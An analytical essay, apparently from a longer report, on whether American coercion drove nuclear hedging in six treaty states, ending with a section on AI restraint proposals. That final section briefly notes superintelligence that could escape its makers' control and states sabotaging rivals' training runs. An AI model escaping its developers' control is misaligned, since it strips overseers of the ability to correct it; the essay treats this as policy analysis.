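Germany and the Netherlands score by far the highest on this measure, while South Korea and Taiwan never passed laboratory scale. South Korea and Taiwan would top a ranking by secret work, since the other four states have no known cases. The dataset gives most weight to plant size, and the largest plants among the six belong to an openly inspected export business.

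Neither South Korea nor Taiwan ever ran a pilot plant, but the United States and its allies had blocked the plants that both governments tried to buy. Treating latency as hedging would therefore make coercion look very effective, even though the absence of plants is weak evidence of how much either government still wanted a weapons option.

Taiwan's entry also covers just two of its eighteen years of hedging, because McKinney counts facilities in operation. This omits the plants that Taiwan failed to buy and its unused hot cell of 1988. Canada's entry for 1990–93, by contrast, includes laboratory work too small to count as a plant on the hedging scale.

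The dataset records which facilities states built in secret, so a researcher could count those instead of large ones. That count would be a closer measure of hedging, though it would still miss any facility that nobody has discovered.

### How selection can imitate an effect

Suppose that 30 states join the treaty. Ten of them strongly want the bomb, and a powerful ally threatens eight of these. The other 20 do not want it, and the ally threatens only two of them. Suppose also that threats have no effect on hedging, and that 60 per cent of the states that want the bomb will hedge, compared with 10 per cent of the others. On average, the outcome is as follows.

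| | Threatened | Of whom hedge | Not threatened | Of whom hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly want the bomb | 8 | 4.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Do not want it | 2 | 0.2 | 18 | 1.8 |
| All | 10 | 5 (50%) | 20 | 3 (15%) |

Hedging is more than three times as common among the ten threatened states as among the other twenty, although the threats had no effect. The whole gap arises because eight of the threatened states wanted the bomb, compared with two of the others.

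Selection can also hide a real benefit of coercion. If threats halved the chance of hedging in both groups, an average of 2.5 of the ten threatened states would hedge, or 25 per cent, while the rate among the others would still be 15 per cent. A researcher who compared only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that coercion encourages hedging.

The solution is to compare states that wanted the bomb equally. In the first example, the two groups then have the same rate, at 60 per cent in one comparison and 10 per cent in the other. But nobody can directly observe how much a government wants nuclear weapons, so researchers rely on signs such as an existing weapons program. They also need enough states that wanted the bomb but were not threatened, and these are rare because states that want the bomb are usually threatened. Among the six, only Taiwan joined the treaty without a threat while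 it had a weapons program under way.

Threats also depend on what the stronger state can do. *Securing guarantees*, a University of Texas dissertation, argues that great powers threaten sanctions when they can impose them and offer stronger security guarantees when they cannot. Bell (2023) likewise traces the success of American nonproliferation policy partly to military, economic and civilian nuclear power, which allows Washington to change other states' incentives. If the dissertation is right, some states that were not threatened received extra protection instead. Comparing them with threatened states would then compare threats with guarantees rather than with inaction by a great power.

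Hedging can also come before coercion, as it did in Taiwan. According to McKinney, the political scientists Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found in a 2017 study that American allies tended to receive less American aid and more nonproliferation sanctions once they were latent.

### Sanctions that deter before anyone imposes them

American sanctions have a poor record against weapons programs that are already under way, succeeding in 3 of 22 cases according to the data in Miller's 2018 book that Saunders and colleagues discuss. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading because sanctions work mainly by deterring governments from starting programs. Governments that depend heavily on the United States and expect to be punished hold back, so those that go ahead are mostly the ones with little to lose. Fuhrmann, who reviewed Miller's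 book, compares this to traffic law, where judging whether speeding fines work means looking at drivers who keep to the limit as well as those who get tickets.

Miller's 2014 study combines a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Sanctions deter only if the state depends on the United States, both economically and for its security, and believes the threat. In his book, Miller measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. He treats the threat as credible after 1976 because Congress was by then passing laws that committed the United States to sanctions.

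The pattern over time fits the argument. Nearly a dozen states started weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to a summary of the research by Nicholas Miller of Brown University. Miller found that only insulated and inward-looking governments have pursued the bomb since the late 1970s.

South Korea and Taiwan are among the few states that stopped a nuclear program under American pressure. Both had started their programs before Congress acted and did not expect sanctions. In his doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can stop a program already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

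The reviewers in the roundtable that Saunders and colleagues published accept much of this but raise several objections:

- Fuhrmann points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only six years before Miller's cut-off date of 1976. Miller accounts for whether each state had ratified it, and the results hold. But the treaty may also have changed the rules for everyone, and the two periods overlap too much to separate its effect from that of American law.
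- Julia Macdonald objects that Miller often judges whether a threat was credible by whether the state complied. Taiwan may have believed the threats and carried on anyway, because it expected the Americans to abandon it in any case or thought it could keep the work hidden.
- Jayita Sarkar doubts that the policy was as consistent as the argument requires. The United States largely ignored Pakistan's program while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Sarkar adds that American economic decline in the 1970s weakened Washington's hold over its allies in Europe and Japan.
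- Andrew Coe disputes Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. France and Pakistan may have ignored the rewards on offer because they expected to receive them whether or not they stopped.

Coe's objection matters for low-pressure restraint because such restraint often depends on rewards. If rewards work when a state has to earn them, the failures with France and Pakistan are weak evidence about offers like the one to Sweden, which could get cheap American fuel only for peaceful use.

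Miller's main finding also makes it harder to separate coerced from low-pressure restraint. A government that foresaw the threat and never started a program leaves no record of a specific threat, so it counts as low-pressure even if it held back for fear of sanctions. Some of the low-pressure group's good conduct would then be due to coercion. Open threats would be made mostly against governments that had already accepted the risk of sanctions and were more likely to hedge later. For both reasons, comparing the two groups would make coercion look worse than it is.

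All six countries had ratified the treaty by May 1975, before the date from which Miller considers the threat of sanctions credible. The deterrence he describes therefore cannot explain why they joined, though it may have influenced what they did as members.

Miller's study also covers weapons programs but not hedging. A government that gives up a weapons program for fear of sanctions may settle for an enrichment plant that it can call civilian. This would count as a success for deterrence in Miller's data, but it might also be hedging. The study is therefore good evidence that the threat of sanctions reduces the number of weapons programs, but it doesn't show how the threat affects hedging, if at all.

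### What predicts latency

McKinney studied the acquisition of enrichment or reprocessing, the step before a weapons program, and expected states to copy their neighbours. The thesis uses twelve regression models to estimate the odds that a state reaches laboratory or pilot scale. The models cover 1945 to 2000, and each has about 5,800 to 6,100 observations of one state in one year. A state drops out of the data after its first year with the capability and returns if it closes its facilities, because starting a capability and keeping it are separate decisions.

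The hypothesis that states copy latent neighbours found little support. Only one of the twelve models linked having latent neighbours to becoming latent, even by a lenient statistical standard. In that model, a neighbour with a commercial plant multiplied the odds of reaching laboratory scale by 2.66, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 8.95, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative.

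Other predictors did better. The figures below convert McKinney's coefficients into changes in the odds.

| Predictor | Reaching laboratory scale | Reaching pilot scale |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour with nuclear weapons | About 2.6 times the odds in two models, no clear effect in a third | No clear effect |
| Each long-standing rival | About twice the odds, on weak evidence | No clear effect |
| National power, per 0.01 on an index that runs from 0 to 0.13 | About 1.5 times the odds | About 1.6 times the odds |
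| Democracy, per point on a scale from −10 to 10 | Odds 4 to 5 per cent higher | Odds 13 to 14 per cent higher |
| Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Odds 60 to 67 per cent lower | Odds about 95 per cent lower |

These ranges leave out two figures that look like typing errors. One model shows rivalry reducing latency, which McKinney found puzzling. But the printed margin of error does not match the stated significance, and nearly identical models show an increase of the same size. In another model, the treaty coefficient is a tenth of its value elsewhere, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

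The results for neighbours and rivals suggest that military threats lead states to explore the technology. McKinney reports that Mehta and Whitlark reached a similar conclusion in 2016. They found that states with nuclear-armed rivals were more likely to pursue latency, and that promises of protection from powerful allies did little to prevent it. They also found that pursuing latency was strongly linked to industrial capability, and suggested that some states acquire the technology simply because they can.

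Whether latency makes a threatened state safer is less clear. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latent states are less likely to become targets in military disputes. Mehta and Whitlark, using the same dataset, found that latency did not protect states against disputes in which people died. A government may still hedge because it expects latency to protect it, even if that expectation is wrong.

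Selection could account for much of the apparent restraining effect of treaty membership. Governments with little interest in the bomb joined more readily, and they would probably have built fewer plants anyway. The design of the models also favours the treaty. West Germany reached pilot scale in 1967, two years before it signed, so the pilot-scale models exclude its later years, including decades of enrichment at Gronau as a treaty member.

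McKinney's models also have no variable for energy needs, an omission McKinney acknowledges, and none for threats or sanctions. They leave out nuclear security guarantees because the available data stopped in 1992. The models therefore cannot be used to compare coercion, military threat and energy economics as explanations. Mehta and Whitlark found that uncertain access to energy supplies did not seem to drive states towards latency, although large oil consumers were more likely to pursue it.

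The small number of cases is another reason for caution. McKinney counts 31 states that ever reached laboratory scale and 21 that reached pilot scale, while each model has 13 predictors, so adding or recoding a handful of states could change the results. The effect of national power is probably the most reliable result, since it is large and significant in all twelve models.

### Nuclear power and the states that attract sanctions

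In a 2017 article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller tested more directly whether power reactors encourage weapons programs, using data on both from 1954 to 2000. Many analysts had expected them to, because reactors give a state trained staff, plutonium in used fuel and an excuse to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology.

States with a working power reactor started a weapons program in 0.17 per cent of the years observed, compared with 0.25 per cent for states without one. Counting reactors under construction as well reverses the comparison, with 0.51 per cent for states that had a reactor and 0.20 per cent for states that did not. Both comparisons depend on about 15 new weapons programs. One began in a state with a working reactor, and four began in states with a reactor working or under construction.

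Miller then ran nine regression models to allow for differences in wealth, industry and security. None showed a clear effect of nuclear power, though in seven it was associated with fewer weapons programs. In a model that allowed for economic and industrial capacity, having a reactor working or under construction raised the odds of a weapons program by 40 per cent, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven. Nuclear power also made little difference to whether a weapons program succeeded. Four of the nine states with power programs acquired the bomb, compared with three of the eight without them.

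Sweden, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands appear on Miller's list of 28 states that had nuclear power programs but never pursued weapons. South Korea and Taiwan pursued weapons, but began building power reactors only after starting their weapons programs. West Germany's place on the list is debatable, because it joined France and Italy in a secret weapons project in 1957. The coding Miller uses defines pursuit as important steps towards a bomb, such as a decision by ministers, and the project arguably qualifies.

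Here too, Miller studied weapons programs rather than hedging, so the article is better evidence about whether nuclear power leads to weapons programs than about whether energy needs explain latency.

Miller's explanation for the weak link between nuclear power and weapons is more relevant to coercion. Power programs make a state easier to watch because they involve foreign suppliers, visible sites and inspectors. Miller checked this against 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons.

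| States pursuing weapons | With a power program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments that underestimated the weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years in which the state faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

Governments do not declassify documents at random, as Miller notes, so the first two rows may not represent all the assessments American agencies made. Still, the sanctions figures show that coerced states are also more often ones that the United States can watch closely and whose reactors depend on foreign supplies. The overestimates suggest that Washington sometimes threatened governments that were further from a bomb than it believed.

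Attempts to buy enrichment or reprocessing plants attract particular attention because a small power program rarely justifies the cost of either. In the 1970s the United States opposed such sales to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which said they wanted the technology for nuclear energy. In every case it at least partly blocked the sale or obtained stricter inspections. American pressure was therefore often a response to the first sign on the hedging scale, so it is hard to treat that sign as a result of the pressure.

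All six countries had nuclear power programs, so outsiders had a fair chance of noticing secret weapons work in any of them. The lack of evidence of such work in Canada and the Netherlands is therefore a somewhat stronger sign that there was none, though American intelligence agencies presumably looked less closely at allies they trusted.

Nuclear power programs also gave suppliers leverage. Miller argues that fear of losing nuclear trade helped restrain Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea. For example, most Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting wanted to accept the American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled their fuel. Miller calls these countries easy cases for the argument because all four were allies or friends of the United States and likely to respond to its pressure.

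The result depends heavily on how coercion is defined. Miller groups Sweden with Taiwan and South Korea, but Sweden is low-pressure on the scale used here because no specific threat is known. South Korea is the only one of the six that clearly joined the treaty under threat, and it hedged afterwards. If Sweden also counted as coerced, the share of coerced entrants that hedged would fall from one out of one to one out of two.

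## Whether coercion, threat or energy best explains the cases

Of the six states, only South Korea and Taiwan clearly hedged after joining the treaty. They also faced the most open threats from Washington and were in great danger of invasion. Either coercion or that danger could have caused their hedging, so the two effects have to be separated. Energy is a third possible cause to test, because a state may build enrichment or reprocessing plants simply to supply its reactors.

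The table collects the scores from the six histories. It also rates how serious the danger of attack was for each state and how much its government doubted that a protector would help. These two ratings are judgements based on the histories, and another reader might rate some of them a step higher or lower.

| | South Korea | Taiwan | Sweden | West Germany, later Germany | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
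| Pressure over treaty entry | Coerced | Low | Low | Low, but disputed | Low | Low |
| Pressure over a weapons program after entry | Coerced, 1975–76 | Coerced, 1976–78 and 1988 | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Danger of attack at entry | High | High | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low |
| Doubt about protection at entry | High | Moderate | No formal protector | Moderate | Low | Low |
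| Danger of attack now | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Doubt about protection now | Moderate | High, with no defence treaty | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Power reactors now | 26 | None since 2025 | 6 | None since 2023 | 1 | More than a dozen, all CANDU |
| 1. Enrichment or reprocessing plants | Strong until 1976, absent since | Strong until 1988, absent since | Partial in the 1970s, absent since | Strong | Strong | Absent |
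| 2. Secret or undeclared work | Strong | Strong until 1988, none known since | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| 3. Statements and papers on keeping the option | Strong in the 1970s, partial since | Strong until 1988, very weak since | Absent in government | Partial until 1975, then mostly outside government | None found in government | Absent in government |
| 4. Limits beyond the treaty's minimum | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
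| Hedged after entry? | Yes | Yes, until 1988 | Hardly | Little | No sign of it | No |

### Pressure at equal danger

If coercion causes hedging, a state threatened by its ally should hedge more than a state in similar danger that faced no such threat. South Korea and Taiwan offer the best comparison among states in high danger, because each faced a hostile government that claimed its territory. Canada forced South Korea into the treaty, while Taiwan joined without being threatened and was hedging before Washington first threatened it.

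West Germany and the Netherlands allow a second comparison. Washington pressed West Germany harder, and West Germany hedged slightly more, as the coercion explanation requires. Their hedging scores differ only because Bonn reserved the option of a European bomb. But West Germany was also on the front line, so its greater danger could explain the difference just as well.

Australia, which is not among the six, also hedged without being coerced. According to Lanoszka, it tried to obtain tactical nuclear weapons from Britain between 1956 and 1963, and then looked into making its own. Britain announced in January 1968 that it would withdraw its forces from Southeast Asia, and the United States was starting to think about leaving Vietnam. When Australia signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Prime Minister John Gorton said that the treaty was not binding until Australia ratified it. His government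 planned a 500-megawatt power reactor with a weapons option in mind and made a secret nuclear agreement with France. A Labor government that favoured disarmament ratified the treaty in 1973, and Lanoszka finds no sign that American threats influenced the decision.

So governments can hedge without being coerced. It is harder to tell whether coercion makes a government that already wants the bomb hedge more or less, because coercion could have either effect.

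### How coercion could raise or lower hedging

A threat can stop a purchase without changing why a government wanted to make it. Park cancelled the French plant but still doubted American protection, and Taiwan's generals still expected to face China alone. Sweden, by contrast, had lost interest in the bomb before it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A coerced state therefore hedges more than a willing one because it still has its original reasons for wanting the bomb, not because it was coerced.

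Resentment could add to the demand. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (July 2026) complained that Washington was willing to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium. South Korean ministers made much the same complaint about Japan in 1975. But this resentment has mostly led Seoul to ask openly for equal treatment, and there is no evidence that it motivated the undeclared experiments.

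Kelly (2025), in *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation*, argues that coercion is especially damaging between democracies because it undermines the American claim to lead a community of free states. A democratic ally that Washington had coerced could restrict American use of its bases, stay out of American projects against China or Russia, or withdraw from joint technology work. Kelly calls this "hedging", meaning keeping a distance from Washington rather than keeping a route to the bomb. The argument applies better to a future dispute than to the 1970s, when neither South Korea nor Taiwan was a democracy.

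Coercion may also make a state distrust its protector. A government that gives in once may expect more demands, and Lanoszka cites research by the political scientist Todd Sechser which found that weak states resist strong ones partly for this reason. Taiwan faced broader American demands after each promise it made, which would have confirmed this fear. Such a government has a reason to hedge, though no known document shows Taiwanese officials thinking this way.

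Coercion also reduces hedging in some ways, most clearly by limiting access to fuel technology. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimates in KEI's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* (2026) that Japan could assemble a uranium weapon in six months to a year, while South Korea would need more than two years just to produce the material. South Korean industry is about as capable as Japan's. The difference is mainly that Japan has fuel plants, while American consent rules have kept South Korea from building them.

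Closer inspection can make secret work harder to hide. Lanoszka credits American intelligence, more than sanctions, with stopping Taiwan. A law threatening sanctions for uninspected enrichment took effect in August 1977, and within a year American officials found Taiwan doing enrichment research anyway. But intelligence and sanctions were not entirely separate, since the Americans gained some of their access to Taiwan's laboratories by threatening its supply of reactor fuel.

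Fear of being coerced again is the most ambiguous of these effects. It may persuade a government to stop, or only to be more discreet, as Park was when he asked for nuclear development without much noise. South Korea's later experiments were so small that either the government had mostly given up or the scientists were trying not to attract attention.

Coercion clearly reduced what South Korea and Taiwan could build, but its effect on what they wanted is much less clear. Scholars who disagree about whether coercion worked are often judging different effects.

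### Troops, threats and guarantees

Over half of the thirty or so states that considered nuclear weapons were aligned with the United States, by Lanoszka's count. Five of NATO's fourteen other members had considered them by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact. American protection evidently did not always remove an ally's interest in the bomb, and Lanoszka's general argument is that American threats did less to remove it than many scholars suppose. The argument runs as follows:

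1. An ally cannot be sure that its protector would risk nuclear war to save it, so it looks for more than a written promise.
2. Conventional troops on its territory are the best evidence of commitment. They can help hold off an invasion, and an attack on them would draw the protector into the war.
3. If the protector withdraws many of them without much consultation, the ally starts to doubt the guarantee and may look for its own deterrent.
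4. The protector then finds it hard to reverse the damage. It has to promise that troops will stay after showing that it wants them to leave, and a threat to withdraw the rest would confirm the ally's fears.
5. Its best remaining lever is the ally's need for its money, technology or fuel, and some allies need these much less than others.

It is easier to keep an ally from starting a weapons program than to make it stop one. Nuclear promises also do little to reassure an ally once troops start to leave, as a conversation in Seoul in 1977 shows. A South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States give South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador thought this made no sense, since South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. But President Carter now planned to withdraw American ground troops.

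Lanoszka finds that changes in American protection explain why West Germany, Japan and South Korea became interested in nuclear weapons or the means to make them. American pressure does not explain why West Germany and Japan made clear promises of restraint, and the evidence on South Korea is inconclusive.

This account fits the timing of the cases well, but Lanoszka sets a high standard for successful coercion. If the ally's interest in nuclear weapons survives or returns, he counts the pressure as a partial failure, even when the ally has lost its reactor or reprocessing plant. He also treats enrichment and reprocessing as suspect only when a state pursues them without proper inspections or international agreements. That definition sensibly excludes the Netherlands, a benign case, but it also means he does not test whether uncoerced states use inspected plants as a hedge.

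Norway does not fit well with the view that allies want nuclear weapons when they lack American troops. It bordered the Soviet Union and refused to host American bases, yet its military leaders considered nuclear weapons only briefly. Lanoszka attributes this to Norway's difficult terrain and domestic politics. Norway also never had American troops to lose, so allies may be alarmed by the withdrawal of protection rather than by a low level of it.

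Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices* (*The Nonproliferation Review*), takes a more hopeful view of coercion based on two of the same countries, West Germany and South Korea. The article argues that neither threats nor guarantees work well alone. An ally that receives only one is likely to stay under its protector's umbrella while secretly developing its own nuclear capability. Combining them gives the ally less reason to want the bomb and adds a penalty for pursuing it.

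South Korea fits this argument. It gave up the French plant when Ford combined threats with reassurance, and its interest revived when Carter's election put the US troop presence in doubt. Taiwan, which Korda does not use as a case, may be even better evidence. Washington increased its threats in the late 1970s while ending its defence treaty, and the secret work resumed within a few years.

Neither Canada nor the Netherlands needed threats to hold back, so Korda's advice makes most sense for allies that already want a bomb. The advice is also hard to apply, because the threats must not damage the guarantee. Threatening to withhold reactor fuel meets that condition better than threatening to withdraw troops, and Korda's and Lanoszka's arguments are compatible on this point.

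### Danger and doubt

If military threat explains hedging, states should hedge more when danger and doubt about allied protection grow, and less when they recede, whether or not anyone has coerced them. The first half of this prediction fits the cases well. West Germany turned towards the bomb when it expected American troop cuts, and South Korea did so when such cuts took place. Taiwan's program began in response to China's first nuclear test and continued as Washington moved closer to Beijing. Australia became more interested in making its own bomb as its protectors were leaving the region.

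In most of these cases, doubt about the protector mattered more than anything the enemy did. Park's weapons program followed the American decision to withdraw a division, not the North Korean attack on his residence two years earlier. Lanoszka thinks an adversary's behaviour helps to explain the start of the country's nuclear efforts in only one of his three main cases, Japan. But doubt about a protector leads states to seek weapons only if they also face some threat. The United States removed large numbers of troops from Western Europe in the 1990s, and its allies there did not respond by seeking the bomb, because the Soviet threat had gone.

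The second half of the prediction fits the cases less well, because several states stopped hedging while the danger remained or grew. Australia ratified the treaty just as the Americans were pulling out of Vietnam. Sweden dropped its plans in 1966, when the Soviet Union was no less powerful than before. Taiwan has done no known weapons work since 1988, although the danger from China has grown.

Danger did revive interest in nuclear weapons in Taiwan. In July 1995, shortly after China fired missiles that landed near the island, President Lee Teng-hui publicly suggested reconsidering them. He later said that Taiwan could develop them but would not, according to Lanoszka. In Germany, Sweden and Canada, doubts about Washington since 2025 have likewise led to speeches, polls and talks with France, but no new enrichment or reprocessing plant with a military purpose. Danger and doubts about Washington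 therefore explain interest in nuclear weapons better than they explain government action.

Supplier controls and domestic opposition account for some of the gap. The danger itself may also discourage hedging, because a government moving towards a bomb is vulnerable to attack until it has one. KEI points to Iran, whose enrichment program brought it close enough to a weapon to provoke American and Israeli attacks but not close enough to deter them. Experts it quotes expect that China, Russia or North Korea might try to stop South Korea or Japan at the same stage, perhaps with cyberattacks at first. If Seoul and Tokyo draw this lesson from Iran, greater danger could make them more cautious, but they could equally conclude that they have no better option than to hedge.

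### Reactor fleets and enrichment plants

South Korea's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, said in November 2025 that his country wanted enrichment and reprocessing for purely economic purposes, as Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025) reports. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* warns that the same plants would let South Korea make bomb material during an active debate about a national deterrent. Wi's claim cannot be checked directly, but the general idea that fuel needs drive enrichment can be. If it is right, enrichment plants should be where the reactors are.

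The table below estimates each country's yearly enrichment need from its reactor capacity, at 140,000 SWU for every 1,000 megawatts. South Korea's 26 reactors have a combined capacity of about 26,000 megawatts, according to *U.S. Backs South Korea’s Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear-Powered Submarine Ambitions*. A few of them are Canadian-type units that don't need enriched uranium.

| | Power reactors | Enrichment needed each year | Enrichment capacity |
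|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 26 | A little over 3 million SWU | None |
| Sweden | 6 | About 1 million SWU | None |
| Netherlands | 1 | About 67,000 SWU | 5.1 million SWU |
| Germany | None | None | 3.6 million SWU |
| Taiwan | None | None | None |
| Canada | More than a dozen | None, as its reactors use natural uranium | None |

Domestic need would produce almost the opposite pattern. The two countries with enrichment plants have one working power reactor between them, and neither of the two countries that need the most enrichment has a plant. The Dutch plant has about 75 times the capacity the country's reactor requires.

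The energy explanation fits Germany slightly better when history is taken into account. West Germany had a large reactor fleet when the Gronau plant opened in 1985, so fuel needs could help explain why it was built. But Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and Urenco is now expanding Gronau. If domestic need had kept the plant open, it should have shrunk or closed along with the reactors.

Export trade explains both plants much better. Urenco's chief executive says in World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels* that the company serves more than 50 customers in over 20 countries. Urenco plans to add 2.5 million SWU of yearly capacity. Figures from the International Panel on Fissile Materials show that most of it will be at Almelo in the Netherlands, which has one power reactor.

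South Korea exports ships, cars and reactors but has no enrichment business. Trade is part of the reason, but the need for American consent is more important. During the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, Seoul asked for advance permission to enrich uranium and to reprocess American-supplied fuel but did not get it, according to *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium Enrichment* (Kim, 2026).

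The October 2025 summit promised progress, but Washington still controls the pace. Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reports that South Korea's presidential security office blames delays in investment projects for the lack of progress in the talks since June. Seoul had promised $350 billion of investment in the same deal. Neither commitment is legally conditional on the other, but they have become linked in practice.

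Saudi Arabia, which has no power reactors, provides a sharper contrast. Its July 2026 agreement with the United States leaves open enrichment on Saudi territory, subject to a two-year joint study. Kim writes that a day after the signing, President Trump said the agreement would take effect only if Saudi Arabia normalised relations with Israel. Neither the enrichment provision nor Trump's condition has much to do with the country's need for reactor fuel.

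The Dutch and the West Germans did not have to ask permission in the same way, because they had developed their own centrifuges. They also founded Urenco in 1970, four years before India's nuclear explosion made exporters much more cautious. South Korea was trying to buy its technology and signed its French contract a year after that explosion. When a country entered the business and whether it owned the technology seem to matter more than the size of its reactor fleet.

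Energy economics helps to explain why Sweden and Canada have no enrichment plants, since supplier vetoes account for only some of the states without them. Sweden has a sizeable fleet of six reactors, and no known American demand stops it from enriching uranium, but buying enrichment abroad has been cheaper than building a plant. Canada chose reactors that do not need enriched fuel. Energy economics does not explain why the Netherlands and Germany have so much enrichment capacity.

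### Japan as an outside check

Japan has high latency, dangerous neighbours and many reactors, but it has faced little open coercion. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. The Ford administration did not press Japan as hard as it could have, and Lanoszka attributes the ratification mainly to domestic politics and an agreement on inspections that Japan found acceptable. If coercion were the main cause of hedging, Japan should look more like Canada than South Korea.

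The timing of Japan's interest in sensitive nuclear technology fits the explanation that states hedge when they face a threat and doubt their ally's protection. That interest followed China's 1964 nuclear test and grew as the American position in Vietnam worsened, when Tokyo made centrifuges a national priority. Japan has both enrichment and reprocessing technology, and it owns about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which KEI says roughly eight tonnes are in Japan. Those eight tonnes would be enough for about a thousand bombs, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each.

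KEI calls Japan's policy a deliberate hedge and quotes Richard Samuels, a Japan specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that the Japanese never found American protection completely credible. Dalton is more cautious about the motive and notes that Japan remains committed to recycling plutonium as reactor fuel. Japan had more than fifty power reactors before the Fukushima accident of 2011 and has almost no fuel of its own, so a civilian reason for recycling was at least plausible. Because Japan faced both a serious threat and a high need for energy, its case cannot show which mattered more.

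Japan's case also suggests a motive that has little to do with any of the three explanations. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, argues that some governments stop short of the bomb because the capacity to build one is useful in negotiations. Volpe writes that in the 1960s Japan played up the prospect of going nuclear to persuade the United States to return Okinawa, which it had held since the Second World War. The best time to bargain is when a state has just acquired enrichment or reprocessing, because a state that goes much further finds it harder to convince others that it will stop in return for concessions.

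Lanoszka doubts that allies often bluff in this way. A signal strong enough to alarm Washington might also alarm an enemy, and a weaker one might achieve nothing. Bluffing would also be a strange risk for an ally that is worried because it cannot predict its protector's behaviour, since it would have to predict how the protector would respond. Still, West Germany's defence minister Strauss privately described the weapons option as a bargaining chip. In such cases the ally puts pressure on its protector, so a record of American threats covers only one side of the relationship.

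The most useful comparison is between Japan and South Korea. Both had nuclear-armed neighbours, doubts about American protection and large plans for nuclear power. Washington let Japan start up its reprocessing plant in 1977, after blocking South Korea's. Japan then built its capacity openly, while South Korean scientists did small, undeclared experiments. Coercion may therefore have changed the form of hedging more than the desire for it, since a state that can run a large plant under inspection has little need for secret experiments. But this is only one pair of countries, and South Korea's earlier weapons program was much of the reason Washington treated it differently.

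### What six cases cannot settle

None of the six states was coerced while it was safe, so the cases cannot show how coercion affects a government that has little fear of attack. High danger without coercion occurs clearly only in Taiwan, during the three years between its ratification in 1970 and the first American threat. Taiwan hedged both in those years and afterwards. It is impossible to know how much it would have hedged in the 1980s without American coercion.

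South Korea and Taiwan also became democracies in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American controls remained in place. Either democracy or the controls could explain why both countries hedged less afterwards. It would help to compare them with a country that kept its military government under the same controls, or one that became a democracy without them, but the six countries include neither.

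The evidence is uneven as well, since experiments as small as South Korea's might have escaped notice in a country that inspectors trusted.

Because only two states clearly hedged, the answer also depends heavily on how one interprets a few facts. If the South Korean government knew about the laser experiments of 2000, the country kept hedging for a quarter of a century after it gave in to American pressure. If the scientists acted alone, official hedging may have ended in the early 1980s, when Chun closed the weapons institutes, and the coercion of 1975 and 1976 would look much more successful.

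## What the comparison implies for AI restraint under pressure

AI restraint under pressure means a state accepting limits on training AI models, or on its computing power, because another state threatens to cut off its chips, markets or protection. No state has yet signed an agreement to such limits, but some proposals rely on these threats and openly draw on nuclear nonproliferation. In the nuclear cases, pressure was more reliable at eliminating plants and reactors than at ending states' desire for them. How far this applies to AI depends partly on how much of a state's AI capability anyone could remove.

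### Threats and benefits in the proposals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could let one state dominate the others or could escape its makers' control. A state that saw a rival getting close to building it might therefore corrupt the rival's training runs, attack the power supply of its data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat would also give states the leverage to demand inspections. They doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and no state could verify that the others had stopped.

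The six nuclear histories are a poor guide to threats of sabotage, because Washington mostly threatened its allies with the loss of credits, reactors and fuel. A closer case is Iran, where senior clerics questioned treaty membership after attacks on nuclear sites.

An older plan relies more on benefits. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share the gains with poorer members and deny chips to states that stay outside. He based the plan on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered help with civilian nuclear energy. O'Keefe warned that a member might take the shared chips and AI models and then leave.

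*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty, and it combines benefits with threats. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members could keep using AI chips under inspection. States outside the coalition could not buy chips or the machines that make them. Members could punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or air strikes.

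For countries other than China, American think tanks have mostly discussed bargains. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage for deals with states that are not firmly aligned with either side. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, proposed giving other countries access to useful AI applications so they would feel less need for their own frontier computing power.

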